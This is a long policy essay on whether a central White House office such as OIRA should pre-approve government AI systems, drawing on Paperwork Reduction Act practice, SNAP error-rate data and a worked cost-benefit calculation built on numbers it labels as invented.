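Ginsburg complained in 1984 that OIRA saw draft rules only after agencies had worked on them for so long that review became "a confrontation with the agency over the end product". In January 1985 Reagan ordered agencies to send OMB their regulatory plans every year. Melberth (2008), writing for the watchdog group OMB Watch in *Rulemaking Process and the Unitary Executive Theory*, describes this change as a grab for power. Revesz sees early involvement as good management because it lets OIRA deal with problems before a draft is finished.

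Review can work even when the reviewer never objects. An agency that expects a question about alternatives has reason to consider them early, while changing course is still easy. This benefit is hard to measure because OIRA's records don't include bad drafts that were never submitted.

With AI, the reviewer could ask an agency to compare a tool with the process it replaces, which would be more useful than a forecast. A 2020 study for ACUS suggested that an agency adopting an AI tool should keep deciding a random sample of cases the old way and compare the results. Gavoor and Teperdjian call this essential. An agency that knew it would have to show such a comparison would plan for it from the start. But if the reviewer can't tell a good test from a bad one, or isn't willing to refuse approval, sponsors will mainly learn to write better applications.

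### The record of blocking protections

Critics of OIRA say central review has mostly served to stop agencies from protecting people. Jim Tozzi, an OMB official under Reagan, spoke of a "rebuttable presumption against regulation". Melberth told Congress that OMB earned the nickname "black hole" by holding on to rules from agencies that resisted it, and that review had led to weaker protections. Shapiro and Murphy grant that review can be valuable, but write that it "commonly delays, kills, or alters rules without public explanation". Steinzor (2012) would end White House review of individual rules and let the President control agencies through the people he appoints to run them.

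Bagley and Revesz trace the bias to how the process is designed. The White House examines new rules closely, gives little attention to the removal of rules, and does not review an agency's failure to act.

Eighteen years later, as head of OIRA, Revesz answered the critics by saying that central review is "not a force for delay or weakening". He traced it to a statistical board that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933, long before Reagan. He argued that good benefit-cost analysis catches rules that are too lax as well as those that are too strict, and that settling disputes between agencies saves time. Defenders can also point to support from both parties. The American Constitution Society's *Taming White House Review of Federal Agency Regulations* (2018), which criticizes the review, acknowledges that every president since Reagan has kept and deepened it. According to the Mercatus Center,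 seven former OIRA heads, appointed by presidents of both parties, wrote to the Senate in 2012 to support extending it to the independent agencies.

The bipartisan record is weak evidence on safety. Presidents may keep the review because it gives them a say over agencies, and former heads of an office tend to think well of it. The better reply is that a president can change what the office examines, so the bias isn't built into central review. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, note that special interests may seek delay and weak rules as often as strict ones. They propose that OIRA also examine petitions asking agencies to regulate, so that it could catch protections an agency had wrongly failed to issue. Current policy instead speeds up review of rules that remove regulation.

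For AI, the objection largely reverses, because a habit of saying no would protect people from bad systems. The reviewer would still miss inaction, since it would see the model one agency proposed but not the backlog another never tried to clear. The habit of saying no also isn't guaranteed, because a White House that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, as the present one does, could tell the office to hurry systems through.

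## The case against central review

Critics of central review claim that it delays good systems and that it moves risk to places nobody reviews without reducing the total. Either claim could be true without the other. An office that caught every dangerous system but took a year over each decision would delay the good ones and could still reduce harm. If agencies sent it only their safest projects, even an office that answered within a day might not reduce harm. The two problems also have different remedies, since hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but does nothing about systems that agencies never submit.

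### How a sensible rule hardens

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, explains how a rule that looks reasonable on paper can cause delay. Her first example is the federal information security law, FISMA, which offers about 300 security measures from which a competent team should pick the ones that suit its software. In practice, she writes, agencies routinely make teams implement all 300 before launch, which adds months and sometimes years.

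The cause is that several layers of managers must approve a launch, and most of them can't judge which measures matter. A compliance officer who lets a team skip some will take the blame if anything goes wrong, but has little to lose from a late launch. Everyone in the chain must accept the risk of skipping a measure, so a single objection sends the team back to the full list. That leaves less time for testing, so Pahlka thinks the software ends up less secure as well as late.

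Pahlka expected the same to happen with AI, as departments, bureaus and divisions each turned White House principles into a stricter memo of their own. In one case, an official running a health data program told researchers that programs submitting data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary statistics. The agency eventually corrected the mistake. The Biden administration's draft memo on federal AI also told agencies to consider not deploying a system after "negative feedback" from the public. She feared officials would treat any complaint as a reason to stop, and OMB clarified the wording in a later version.

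These examples are better evidence about agencies than about central reviewers. The security law lets teams choose, but the agency's own managers and compliance officers take that choice away. A central office with real expertise might help by ruling that a project needs 40 measures instead of 300, which would take the blame off the compliance officer. But its approval would have to replace some of the signatures below it. Otherwise it would give somebody one more chance to object, and every layer below would prepare for the strictest question the office might ask. Pahlka saw agencies' Chief AI Officers becoming an extra layer of this kind, and described much of their work as running another approval step for purchases.

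### Mail sorting and the missing comparison

The most detailed objections to the draft memo came in a letter to OMB from Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with federal agencies on machine learning. Pahlka helped write it, so the letter and her essay are not independent evidence. The letter supported much of the draft, including its requirement for testing in real conditions. It objected that the draft applied the same safeguards to almost any AI that affected "government benefits or services", a phrase the draft did not define. Read literally, the phrase could cover campsite permits and the price a postal clerk charges for a package.

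Critics gave the mail as an extreme example. The Postal Service began using machines to read digits on envelopes in 1965. The draft's safeguards would let customers opt out in favor of a human, so somebody would have to sort their letters by hand. By contrast, the tax service's staff were still typing in the numbers from paper returns in 2023, although computers had been able to read digits for decades, and the backlog had reached 10.2 million returns.

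The signatories were describing what a strict reading of a draft might require, and no mail was actually stopped. Better drafting can deal with much of the problem. The signatories asked OMB to cover only AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision, and the current definition of high-impact AI uses nearly the same words.

The problem the signatories raised about exemptions is harder to fix by redrafting. The draft allowed a Chief AI Officer to exempt a system from the safeguards, but the signatories expected few to do so, because an official who waives a requirement invites scrutiny and gains little. The same caution could make officials reluctant to grant waivers today, although the present White House is pushing them to be less cautious.

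One approval process can also hold up the safety checks that another requires. To test a tool for bias, an agency needs data on the race or sex of the people it affects. Of 25 agencies that had filed plans for such assessments, 21 reported serious data problems. Collecting the missing data can require clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so Stanford RegLab asked OMB not to let that law block the tests OMB wanted.

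The signatories' most useful argument was that a tool should be compared with the process it would replace. Under the draft, an agency should not use a tool that showed significant disparities between groups if the agency could not reduce them. The signatories wanted this to apply only if the tool also failed to reduce disparities relative to the existing process. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 6 percent of one group and 4 percent of another, while caseworkers wrongly reject 12 percent and 6 percent. The model is unfair, but under the draft's wording the agency would have kept the caseworkers, who are worse for both groups.

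### What the 44 percent figure measures

To show how bad existing processes can be, the letter said that human decisions on eligibility for food benefits contain errors 44 percent of the time. The benefits come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which states run under the supervision of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The figure matches the national rate that USDA published for fiscal year 2022, but the letter describes it incorrectly.

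According to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, the rate covers only cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. It counts a case as an error if the state sent an unclear or late notice or skipped a required step, even if the decision was right. In 2023, the overall rate was 44.5 percent, but 17 percent of these decisions were themselves wrong. Pahlka was more careful in her Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024). She put the substantive error rate at one in six and explained that 44 percent included procedural errors, though she too applied both figures to eligibility decisions in general.

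A separate measure, the payment error rate, covers households that do receive benefits. USDA (2026) puts the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent. The latest full-year figure for denials and suspensions comes from a table posted by North Carolina's health department, *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (NCDHHS 2026).

| What counts as an error | Cases covered | National rate |
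|---|---|---|
| Any fault in the decision, notice, timing or procedure | Denied, ended or suspended benefits | 44.5% (2023), 38.3% (2025) |
| A wrong decision | Denied, ended or suspended benefits | 17% (2023) |
| Payment of too much or too little | Households receiving benefits | 10.6% (2025) |

The argument for comparing AI with existing processes still holds after the correction. Wrongly cutting off one in six of the households a state turns away is a poor record, and procedural faults can matter a great deal to a family that never received a notice. But an AI tool with a 30 percent error rate would look like an improvement next to the letter's figure, even though it would be wrong nearly twice as often as the staff it replaced.

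The choice of state matters as much as the choice of measure. In 2025 the broad error rate was 6 percent in South Dakota and 75 percent in Georgia, so the same tool could reduce errors in Georgia and increase them in South Dakota. Existing processes also change. Oklahoma's rate was 49 percent for 2025 and 18 percent for the six months from October 2025, so a tool that beat the old process may not beat the new one.

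Agencies may also prefer a measure that makes them look good. From 2027, states will pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, depending on their payment errors. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that a state which denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. A vendor could sell a state a model that cuts payment errors largely by turning eligible people away. A reviewer who insisted on seeing wrongful denials as well as payment errors would help here, because an agency under financial pressure might not check both unprompted.

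### Risk that moves instead of shrinking

Central review examines a proposed AI system but not the process it would replace. While an agency waits for approval, the existing process keeps making the same mistakes, and nobody records them as harm caused by the delay. A review office could therefore truthfully report that it had stopped ten dangerous systems without knowing whether the public was better off.

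Sponsors can also avoid review by changing what they submit. An agency might call a scoring model a tool for setting priorities, or split it into three components, none of which is a principal basis for a decision. In *The Case for Abolishing Centralized White House Regulatory Review*, Steinzor (2012) describes how car makers did something similar with vehicle standards. Light trucks escaped the fuel-efficiency rules for cars, so manufacturers put passenger compartments on truck beds. The resulting sport utility vehicles were top-heavy and prone to rolling over. The manufacturers were exploiting a gap in a standard rather than avoiding pre-approval, but the example shows that a relabeled product can carry a risk the original did not.

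Individual employees can get around review even more easily. A caseworker tired of waiting for an approved tool can paste a claimant's file into a free chatbot. The agency then has no test results, no record of the chatbot's output and no control over the claimant's data. It would have had all three with even a mediocre approved system.

Only evidence can show how often any of this happens, and logic alone doesn't establish the stronger claim that review leaves total risk unchanged. That claim requires most of the harmful activity to continue elsewhere and do as much damage there. Some of it will stop, for instance when an agency drops a bad model rather than defend it to the reviewer. The old processes are also sometimes reviewed. The SNAP error rates come from officials checking samples of past decisions, a kind of scrutiny that many newer AI tools lack.

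A rule that covers only new AI systems lets old and possibly worse ones continue. Governments can close part of the gap by applying the rule to systems already in use, as current US policy does, but agencies then spend their time defending software that has worked for decades, such as the mail sorter. Even a broad AI rule leaves out clerks working from paper files, who may be the biggest source of error.

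### When the veto blocks a protection

OIRA's progressive critics, who want more protective rules, not fewer, raise a separate objection to central review. The main ones are Steinzor, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who worked at EPA under Obama, and the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank. Steinzor was the center's president and Heinzerling was a member, so they amount to one school of thought.

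Steinzor's main example is coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations. After about a billion gallons of ash sludge spilled in Tennessee, EPA drafted a proposal to regulate it as hazardous waste. The draft came out of OIRA's review in May 2010 as three options, one of which would have let existing dumps operate unchanged for the rest of their useful lives. The cost estimates now included up to $233.5 billion in losses from a "stigma effect", on the theory that strict disposal rules would frighten buyers away from recycled ash. The analysis assumed that recycling would fall by about half, and its only support for that figure was the absence of evidence against it. Based on its experience with other hazardous wastes, EPA did not believe the effect would occur.

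One case proves little about an office that handles hundreds of rules a year. For broader evidence, Steinzor relies on David Driesen, a law professor who examined 25 rules that congressional auditors had identified as significantly affected by OIRA in 2001–02. OIRA's changes weakened 24 of them and were neutral for the other. But the sample covers one short period under one president, and it includes only rules that OIRA changed significantly.

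John Graham, who ran the office at that time, named cases in which it had backed stronger rules. One was EPA's limit on diesel exhaust from trucks, which OIRA supported because the benefits were sixteen times the costs. Steinzor answers that OIRA slowed a later rule on off-road vehicles by demanding more analysis. Graham's examples show that the office sometimes supported protections, but Driesen's count suggests that it usually did not.

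Heinzerling adds a legal objection in *Who Will Run the EPA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Most environmental statutes give the decision to EPA's administrator, and few call for weighing costs against benefits. Yet OMB applies that test to every major EPA rule, and EPA does not issue one without OMB's approval. She writes that this in effect makes OMB's director the administrator's boss. A central reviewer of AI systems could create the same conflict by judging a clinical tool on its savings when health law required the agency to put patients first.

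Delay can weaken a rule, because an agency may accept changes it thinks are wrong just to get the rule out. *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code* (Heinzerling, 2014) reports that in February 2014, 58 of the 114 rules at OIRA had been there for more than 90 days. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, opposed a proposal in *CPR Scholars* to stop the 90-day clock while agencies answer OIRA's questions, because a reviewer could then ask more questions without using up its time. A reviewer would have the same leverage over an agency waiting to launch an AI system, and its demands could make the outcome better or worse depending on whether they were sound.

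### What happens during the wait

The silica rule is the clearest case in which review may have led to deaths. Silica dust causes lung disease in workers who breathe it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent OIRA a proposal to cut the exposure limit in February 2011, and public comment could not begin until September 2013, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from Harmful Silica Dust*. The review lasted 921 days. The Regulatory Review's *Dangerous Dust and Deadly Delay* estimates that the rule could save nearly 700 lives a year. If the review delayed the final rule by as long as it overran its 90-day limit, the delay led to about 1,600 deaths.

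That figure is too simple. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that an 11-month delay had led to about 60 deaths (ISHN, *Safety advocates*, 2012), and at that rate the overrun led to about 150. The rule had also been delayed long before it reached the White House. More than nine and a half years passed between OSHA's consultation with small businesses and the published proposal, and OIRA's review took up only about a quarter of that time.

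Delay holds back bad systems too. *The Automated State* (2024), a law review article on government AI, cites Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused unemployment claimants of fraud, and the automated checks behind the Dutch child-benefit scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021. Each month of delay to either system would have spared people false accusations. But delay only postpones the harm unless someone uses the time to find the fault, and good systems lose value while they wait because the technology ages. Pahlka thinks an AI tool can be out of date within four months.

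To be useful, review would have to change the proposals it covers. Safety+Health's *Washington Update* noted that after 921 days of review, OSHA's silica proposal looked much like the agency's other health rules and matched advice that government scientists had given nearly 40 years earlier. Celeste Monforton, a workplace safety expert, told the magazine that nobody seemed able to explain what had happened in the meantime.

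## The case for reviewing only the riskiest systems

Some people who know the paperwork process well think the amount an outside office has to review matters more than whether it has a veto, which is what supporters and critics of central review mostly argue about. A small staff that must look at everything gives each proposal little attention and makes all of them wait. If the staff looked only at the proposals most likely to do harm, it could in principle catch more problems and cause less delay.

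The best evidence for this view comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick 2025) relies on estimates by Stuart Shapiro, a Rutgers policy scholar who studied the review process for the Administrative Conference of the United States. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviewed a few thousand forms and surveys a year, and Shapiro roughly estimated that it improved only a few hundred of them. About 30 percent of reviews between 2021 and 2024 renewed an existing form without changing it. Public comment adds little in most cases, since fewer than one proposal in ten attracts any.

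Mechanick, who used to work in OIRA's front office, thinks the few hundred useful reviews are worth a great deal. For instance, truck drivers had to file a report on their vehicle's condition even when nothing was wrong. OIRA noticed that 95 percent of the reports listed no defects and worked with the regulators to drop the requirement to file those.

The truck form also shows a problem with reviewing less. Concentrating on a few hundred cases helps only if someone can identify them in advance. A quick screen for danger would probably have missed an existing form like this one, although a screen for wasted hours would have found it.

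### Where to put the threshold

The simplest design is a risk threshold. The central office reviews proposals above it, and sponsors decide on the rest. Clinton's 1993 order set such a threshold for regulations and cut the number OIRA reviewed by roughly three-quarters. The American "high-impact" category and Canada's impact levels also work as thresholds, though American agencies still approve their own high-impact systems.

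A threshold works badly if it measures something other than harm. The PRA applies once an agency puts the same questions to ten "persons", and some critics want a higher number. Mechanick opposes this because the law counts companies, states and universities as persons, so a threshold of 50 would let an agency send a long and costly demand to every major AI company in the country without review. Counting the people an AI system affects would have a similar flaw. A tool that helps a police unit choose 30 suspects a year could do far more damage than one that translates park leaflets for millions.

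The sponsor usually classifies its own project, and it has the most to gain from a low rating. A fixed threshold also gives it a reason to stay just below. This can be good, as when a Canadian department adds real safeguards to bring its risk score down a level. But a sponsor can also split one system into several small ones, or describe the system's scores as advice when staff always follow them.

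Defenders of thresholds can reply that the central office can check the labels itself. It can see a short description of every project, even those below the threshold, and call in any that look misclassified, as OIRA can with planned regulations. It can also recheck a random sample of low ratings. A threshold based on several tests, such as severity, scale and how easily someone can undo a mistake, is harder to dodge than one based on a single number.

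But vague criteria lead cautious officials to send too much for review. OMB said in 2016 that agencies generally don't need clearance to watch people try out a draft form or website, yet some agency paperwork officials kept requiring it for years. OMB repeated the point in a 2024 memo, which it first tested on readers for clarity. Mechanick attributes the officials' caution to the same fear of blame that Pahlka describes in software security. So program staff may underrate an AI tool's risk while the compliance office overrates it, and neither has much reason to get it right.

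### Approving a whole class at once

Many proposals are similar, and reviewing each from scratch wastes time. Under the PRA, OIRA can avoid this through generic clearance, in which it approves a plan for a series of similar surveys. The idea goes back to a 1942 law on federal forms, according to draft guidance from OMB (1999), and OIRA refined it through experiments in the 1980s.

According to Sunstein's 2010 memo, an agency can use a generic clearance when it knows why it needs a set of surveys but can't yet write the questions. Its plan describes the methods, the people it will survey, how it will use the answers and how it will check its own work. It also caps the total hours the public may spend on the surveys each year.

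The plan goes through the full process, including both public comment periods, and its approval lasts up to three years. During that time, each survey needs only a brief check, which OIRA completes within ten working days. If a survey falls outside the plan, OMB sends it back or requires the full process. A plan that only proposes to "survey" the public is too vague to qualify. The National Park Service built a catalog of tested questions and approved sampling methods under one of these clearances, so that a park manager could put together a survey quickly and count its hours toward the cap.

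An AI reviewer could do the same for tools that sort incoming letters by subject. The plan would specify what the tool may do, what data it may see, how many people it may affect in a year and which tests each version must pass. The next office that wanted such a tool would submit its test results instead of a full application.

The analogy is weakest where local conditions matter. Two surveys of park visitors differ little, but a model that works well on one agency's files may work badly on another's, so the plan would have to require a test on each office's own files. A mistake in the plan would also affect every tool approved under it. But the reviewer would be more likely to find the mistake by examining one plan closely than by rushing through fifty applications.

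### When silence counts as approval

Default approval lets a project go ahead if the reviewer misses a deadline. Under ordinary review, an overworked office can hold up a project by doing nothing. Under default approval, the office has to spend effort to stop a project, so it has a reason to concentrate on the cases that worry it.

OIRA introduced a version of this in 2011. The memo *New Fast-Track Process for Collecting Service Delivery Feedback* (Sunstein and Zients, 2011) describes how an agency that has a generic clearance for customer feedback can treat each request as approved unless OMB objects within five working days. Requests must be voluntary, uncontroversial and not burdensome. The agency can't plan to publish the results, and the work must not require statistical rigor, which rules out surveys that will guide major policy or spending decisions. One eligible example is a focus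 group of people who qualify for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, but haven't enrolled. Nearly 50 agencies had signed up by the time the memo came out.

Under default approval, a submission can pass without anyone reading it. A busy period, a staff vacancy or a well-timed batch of submissions would be enough. Reviewers may also protect themselves by objecting to everything just before the deadline, or by asking sponsors to withdraw and resubmit, as OIRA has done with regulations.

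The fast track limits the first danger because OIRA has already examined the plan, so only low-stakes items within it can be approved by default. In ordinary paperwork clearance, an approval gained through a missed OMB deadline lasts only one year. An AI rule could use both safeguards and require a public list of systems approved by default, so that auditors knew where to look. Neither safeguard would make default approval suitable for a system that decides who loses a disability benefit. Drug regulators work to target dates but do not treat a missed date as approval.

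Agencies have used the faster routes unevenly. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies* (2018) reports that new generic and fast-track clearances rose after OIRA publicized them and trained staff in 2011, then fell after agencies had submitted their most suitable candidates and experienced staff had left. Agencies still relied heavily on older generic clearances, but hardly used either route to test forms and websites, one of the purposes OIRA had recommended. The fast track is still in use. The Food and Nutrition Service, the Agriculture Department office that runs food benefits, asked to extend its own clearance in *Comment Request* (2025).

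These routes save time when staff know about them. Even a perfect safety record would be weak evidence that similar routes are safe for AI, because a bad customer survey that slips through only wastes a few minutes of each visitor's time.

### Longer approvals and a single comment period

Mechanick wants Congress to let OMB approve forms for up to five years instead of three. Over 15 years, a permanent form would then go through three reviews instead of five, a 40 percent cut. The overall cut would be smaller because agencies retire some forms sooner. If only renewals that change nothing are counted, it would be about 12 percent of all reviews. He expects the true figure to be closer to 40 percent.

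He would keep expiry dates. OIRA has little power to make an agency fix a form before its approval runs out, so it would lose most of its influence if approvals were indefinite.

His other main proposal would replace the 60-day and 30-day comment periods with a single 30-day period. He estimates that this would cut the usual six-to-nine-month approval time by more than two-thirds. But agencies' own layers of sign-off often cause more delay than public comment does. He hopes, but can only guess, that a shorter official process would give agency leaders a reason to trim them. He also wants OMB to have the power to exempt whole categories by binding rule, because agency lawyers are reluctant to rely on guidance that courts may ignore.

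Congress has not taken this up yet. In *Two Key Steps to Get Rid of the Sludge*, Shapiro (2026) writes that the act has had no meaningful reform since 1995 and that OIRA should spend its limited time where it matters. Pahlka goes further and argues for repeal, in a series that the Niskanen Center, Mechanick's think tank, published alongside his proposals. A pending Senate bill on regulations, S. 1708, uses a threshold to add scrutiny by requiring an extra round of public comment for rules costing more than $100 million a year, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

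A five-year approval would outlast most of the AI software it covered. The PRA's treatment of changes is a better model. According to the Niskanen Center, an agency needs no approval to change only the look of a form, as long as the change doesn't add to the burden or alter the kind of information collected. For a slightly larger change, OMB only has to confirm that it is "non-substantive". A reviewer could treat AI updates the same way, but developers often can't tell whether a new version behaves differently until someone reruns the tests, so each update would have to at least repeat the original tests before it could count as minor.

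### Pilots and monitoring

A pilot lets a sponsor try a system on a few people for a short time before full review. The reviewer then judges real results instead of a forecast, and if the system fails, it hurts fewer people than it would after a full launch. Current US policy already allows such pilots for high-impact AI.

Small trials miss rare harms, however. Suppose a tool makes a disastrous error in 1 case in 100. The chance that a pilot of 300 cases shows no such error is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If the error occurs in 1 case in 1,000, that chance rises to about 74 percent, and a later rollout to 20,000 people would produce around 20 disastrous errors. A pilot can therefore reveal frequent errors, but it gives weak assurance about rare and severe ones.

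Monitoring after launch can partly make up for a lighter review beforehand. Mechanick proposes letting an agency skip public comment on a form if it promises to review users' feedback regularly, perhaps at least every 90 days, and update the form in response. OIRA could shorten the approval if the agency broke its promise. An AI system's sponsor could likewise get a quicker decision in exchange for reporting error rates and complaints and agreeing to switch the system off if they reach a set level.

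Monitoring works for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, such as a misdirected letter. It works poorly when victims don't know that a model was involved, or when the damage is permanent. Once staff have reorganized their work around a system, shutting it down is also harder than refusing it would have been. And if the sponsor does its own monitoring, the central office still has to check that the results are accurate. These are good reasons to keep full prior review for systems that could cause irreversible harm, and to replace some of it with monitoring for other systems.

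### Delegated reviewers

The central office can also delegate approval to reviewers inside the agencies and audit their work. The PRA allows this, and OMB delegated authority to the Federal Reserve Board in 1984. The board has approved its own forms since then. It has a large staff of economists and statisticians, so it is a favorable case for delegation.

Delegation gives the decision to people who know the program, and it removes the central queue. The risk is that a reviewer who works for the sponsor will be too lenient. Whether audits can prevent this depends on how many bad approvals there are. Suppose a delegated reviewer wrongly approves 20 bad systems a year and the center rechecks one approval in ten at random. The center then has an 88 percent chance of rechecking at least one of the 20. If there are only five bad systems, that chance falls to 41 percent. In either case, each bad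 system has a 90 percent chance of escaping the recheck.

Random audits are good at exposing a habitually lax reviewer but bad at stopping a single dangerous system. The center can improve its odds of catching one by auditing the highest-risk approvals more often. It also needs a real penalty for lax reviewers, such as taking back their authority to approve, and auditors skilled enough to recognize a bad system. Government has few such people, so audits would save less staff than time.

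### Small uses that add up

Every design that exempts small projects assesses each one separately. Suppose 200 offices each use a tool that wrongly flags 1 percent of the 1,000 people it handles. Each tool wrongly flags ten people, which may be too few to require review, but together the tools wrongly flag 2,000. A single system with the same error rate that handles 100,000 people wrongly flags 1,000, yet the center reviews only that system. If the small tools run on the same underlying model, they may also make the same mistakes about the same people, so that the housing, benefits and tax offices all flag one family.

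Congress is also exempting more programs from the PRA. Mechanick's *Don't just poke holes in the PRA* (2025) counts 56 bills between 2013 and 2018 that would have exempted some program from the act, of which eight became law, and 241 between 2019 and 2024, of which 16 became law. Each exemption may make sense for its own program, but nobody keeps a central list of the forms that no longer need approval, so OMB can't tell when an exempt form duplicates another. The waste from such duplication can be large. A federal commission found in 1977 that the information required by one set of health funding rules overlapped with 50 to 75 percent of the data the same bureau had already received.

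Light oversight can address much of the combined risk from exempt systems without a return to reviewing everything. The central reviewer can keep a register of these systems that records which model each one uses and how many people it affects. It can cap the total number of people affected by a class of systems, as generic clearance caps paperwork hours, and require a full review once the class reaches the cap. It can also test a widely used model once for every office that relies on it. American agencies already publish yearly AI inventories, which could serve as the register. But OMB requires individual entries only for high-impact uses, so the small systems whose effects need to be added up may not be listed separately.

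## When central review reduces total harm: a worked calculation

Supporters of central review, its critics and those who would keep it for the riskiest systems disagree mostly about quantities. They make different guesses about how often a reviewer spots a bad system, how long good systems wait, and how many sponsors find a way around the process. One formula can hold all these guesses. It compares reviewing a system with leaving the decision to its sponsor, and gives the average gain or loss in dollars:

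> Value of review per system = (1 − d) × [q × c × H − (1 − q) × (T × B + r × V)] − d × m

The table defines the symbols and gives each a value for an invented example. No real program supplied these numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that a system is harmful | 5% |
| H | harm a harmful system does | $2 million |
| c | catch rate, the share of harmful systems that review stops or repairs | 40% |
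| T | delay | 4 months |
| B | monthly benefit of a good system | $10,000 |
| r | share of good systems that review wrongly refuses or drives sponsors to abandon | 2% |
| V | value lost with each of those, beyond the months of waiting | $200,000 |
| d | share of systems that sponsors divert around review | 20% |
| m | extra harm of each diverted system | $20,000 |

The terms in square brackets apply to systems that go through review. Of these, q × c × H is the harm that review prevents, and the rest is the benefit lost when good systems are delayed or wrongly refused. The last term is the loss from diversion.

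### Reviewing 100 systems, or only 20

Suppose sponsors propose 100 systems in a year, five of them harmful, and the rule covers them all. Sponsors divert 20, so the reviewer sees 80, of which four are harmful. The reviewer catches 40 percent of these, or 1.6 on average, which prevents $3.2 million of harm. The 76 good systems each lose four months of benefits, worth $3.04 million in all, and wrongful refusals cost another $0.3 million. The 20 diverted systems do $0.4 million of extra harm. Review therefore produces a net loss of about $0.54 million.

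Delay causes nearly all of that loss. If we counted only harm, and not the benefits people went without, review would have done $2.8 million of good. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about whether to count a month without a useful system as a loss alongside the damage from a bad one.

Now suppose the office reviews only the 20 riskiest systems, and these include four of the five harmful ones. The share of reviewed systems that are harmful rises from 5 to 20 percent. Review prevents somewhat less harm, $2.56 million, but delays far fewer good systems, for a net gain of about $1.92 million.

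That gain depends on picking the right 20 systems. If sponsors understate their risks and only two of the harmful systems end up in the group, the gain falls to about $0.57 million. Even this poor selection is better than reviewing every system in this example, because review produces a net gain as long as the 20 contain at least slightly more harmful systems than a random draw would.

This ranking changes as the harm from each bad system grows. The next table shows the gain or loss in millions of dollars, with every other number unchanged.

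| Harm per harmful system | Review all 100 | Review 20, with 4 harmful | Review 20, with 2 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | −0.54 | 1.92 | 0.57 |
| $5 million | 4.26 | 5.76 | 2.49 |
| $10 million | 12.26 | 12.16 | 5.69 |
| $20 million | 28.26 | 24.96 | 12.09 |

With good classification, reviewing every system reduces total harm once a harmful system would do more than about $9.7 million of damage. The other 80 systems include one harmful one, and reviewing them costs about $3.1 million in delay, refusals and diversion for a 32 percent chance of stopping it. If poor classification leaves three harmful systems among the 80, that threshold falls to about $3.2 million. The case for reviewing everything is strongest when harms are very large and nobody can tell in advance which systems will cause them.

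Modest changes in the other numbers can also determine whether review produces a net gain. A supporter who thinks reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful systems would calculate a gain of about $1.06 million from reviewing all 100. A critic who thinks the wait is eight months would calculate a loss of $3.58 million, although reviewing only the riskiest 20 would still gain $1.4 million.

### What the formula leaves out

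The formula counts the benefits lost while good systems wait for review, but leaves out the harm avoided while bad systems wait. Suppose a harmful system does its $2 million of damage evenly over 40 months and retires on a fixed date. A four-month wait then avoids $200,000 of harm for each harmful system that the reviewer misses. When all 100 systems are reviewed, the reviewer misses 2.4 harmful ones, so the wait avoids $0.48 million of harm, which offsets most of the loss. If the retirement date moves back with the launch date, however, the benefits and harms are only postponed, and the delay matters much less for both.

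The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of review led a sponsor to fix one of the five harmful systems before submitting it, reviewing everything would gain about $0.78 million instead of losing $0.54 million. But the same prospect may discourage people from proposing good systems, and losing ten of those would cancel out the benefit of that one repair.

A single average for H also does not show whether the harm is reversible. When harm is irreversible, monitoring after launch detects it too late, and waiting for better information is worth more.

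Finally, the formula assumes that sponsors divert harmful and harmless systems at the same rate. If three of the five harmful systems were among the 20 that escaped review, reviewing everything would lose about $2.23 million instead of $0.54 million, because the office would spend its time on the systems that least needed it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines a related problem with the release of powerful AI models. Restricting a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while the many small organizations that defend against them need about 1.43 years. Restriction then gives the attackers earlier access, although it may still be worthwhile because it keeps the model from casual misusers. The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release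 policies compared comes out best for some values.

### A second signature

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether to add another check. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organizations in which a project needs approval at every level (hierarchies) with organizations in which any unit can go ahead on its own (polyarchies). Both reject some good projects and accept some bad ones, but a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones.

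Suppose each checker independently approves 90 percent of good systems and 40 percent of bad ones. If five of 100 systems are bad, one checker approves about 85 good systems and two bad ones. Requiring a second checker to agree reduces those numbers to about 77 and 0.8. The second checker therefore blocks about seven good systems for each bad one, which is worthwhile only if a bad system does more than seven times as much harm as a good one does good. If 20 of the 100 were bad, the second checker would block only 1.5 good systems for each bad one, which is the argument for reviewing only the riskiest systems.

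The arithmetic assumes that the two checkers err independently. A central reviewer who reads only the sponsor's own assessment tends to miss what the sponsor missed, so the second review adds delay without catching much. Each check also costs money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost to find the best number of levels. In the invented example, staff time of $10,000 per review would add $0.8 million if central review covered everything and $0.16 million if it covered the riskiest 20.

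How sure a reviewer should be before approving a system also depends on the stakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard rule, which is to approve if the chance that the system is unsafe, times the cost of releasing an unsafe one, is no more than the chance that it is safe, times the cost of holding up a safe one. If releasing an unsafe system costs $2 million and holding up a safe one costs $200,000, the reviewer should approve when the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 9 percent.

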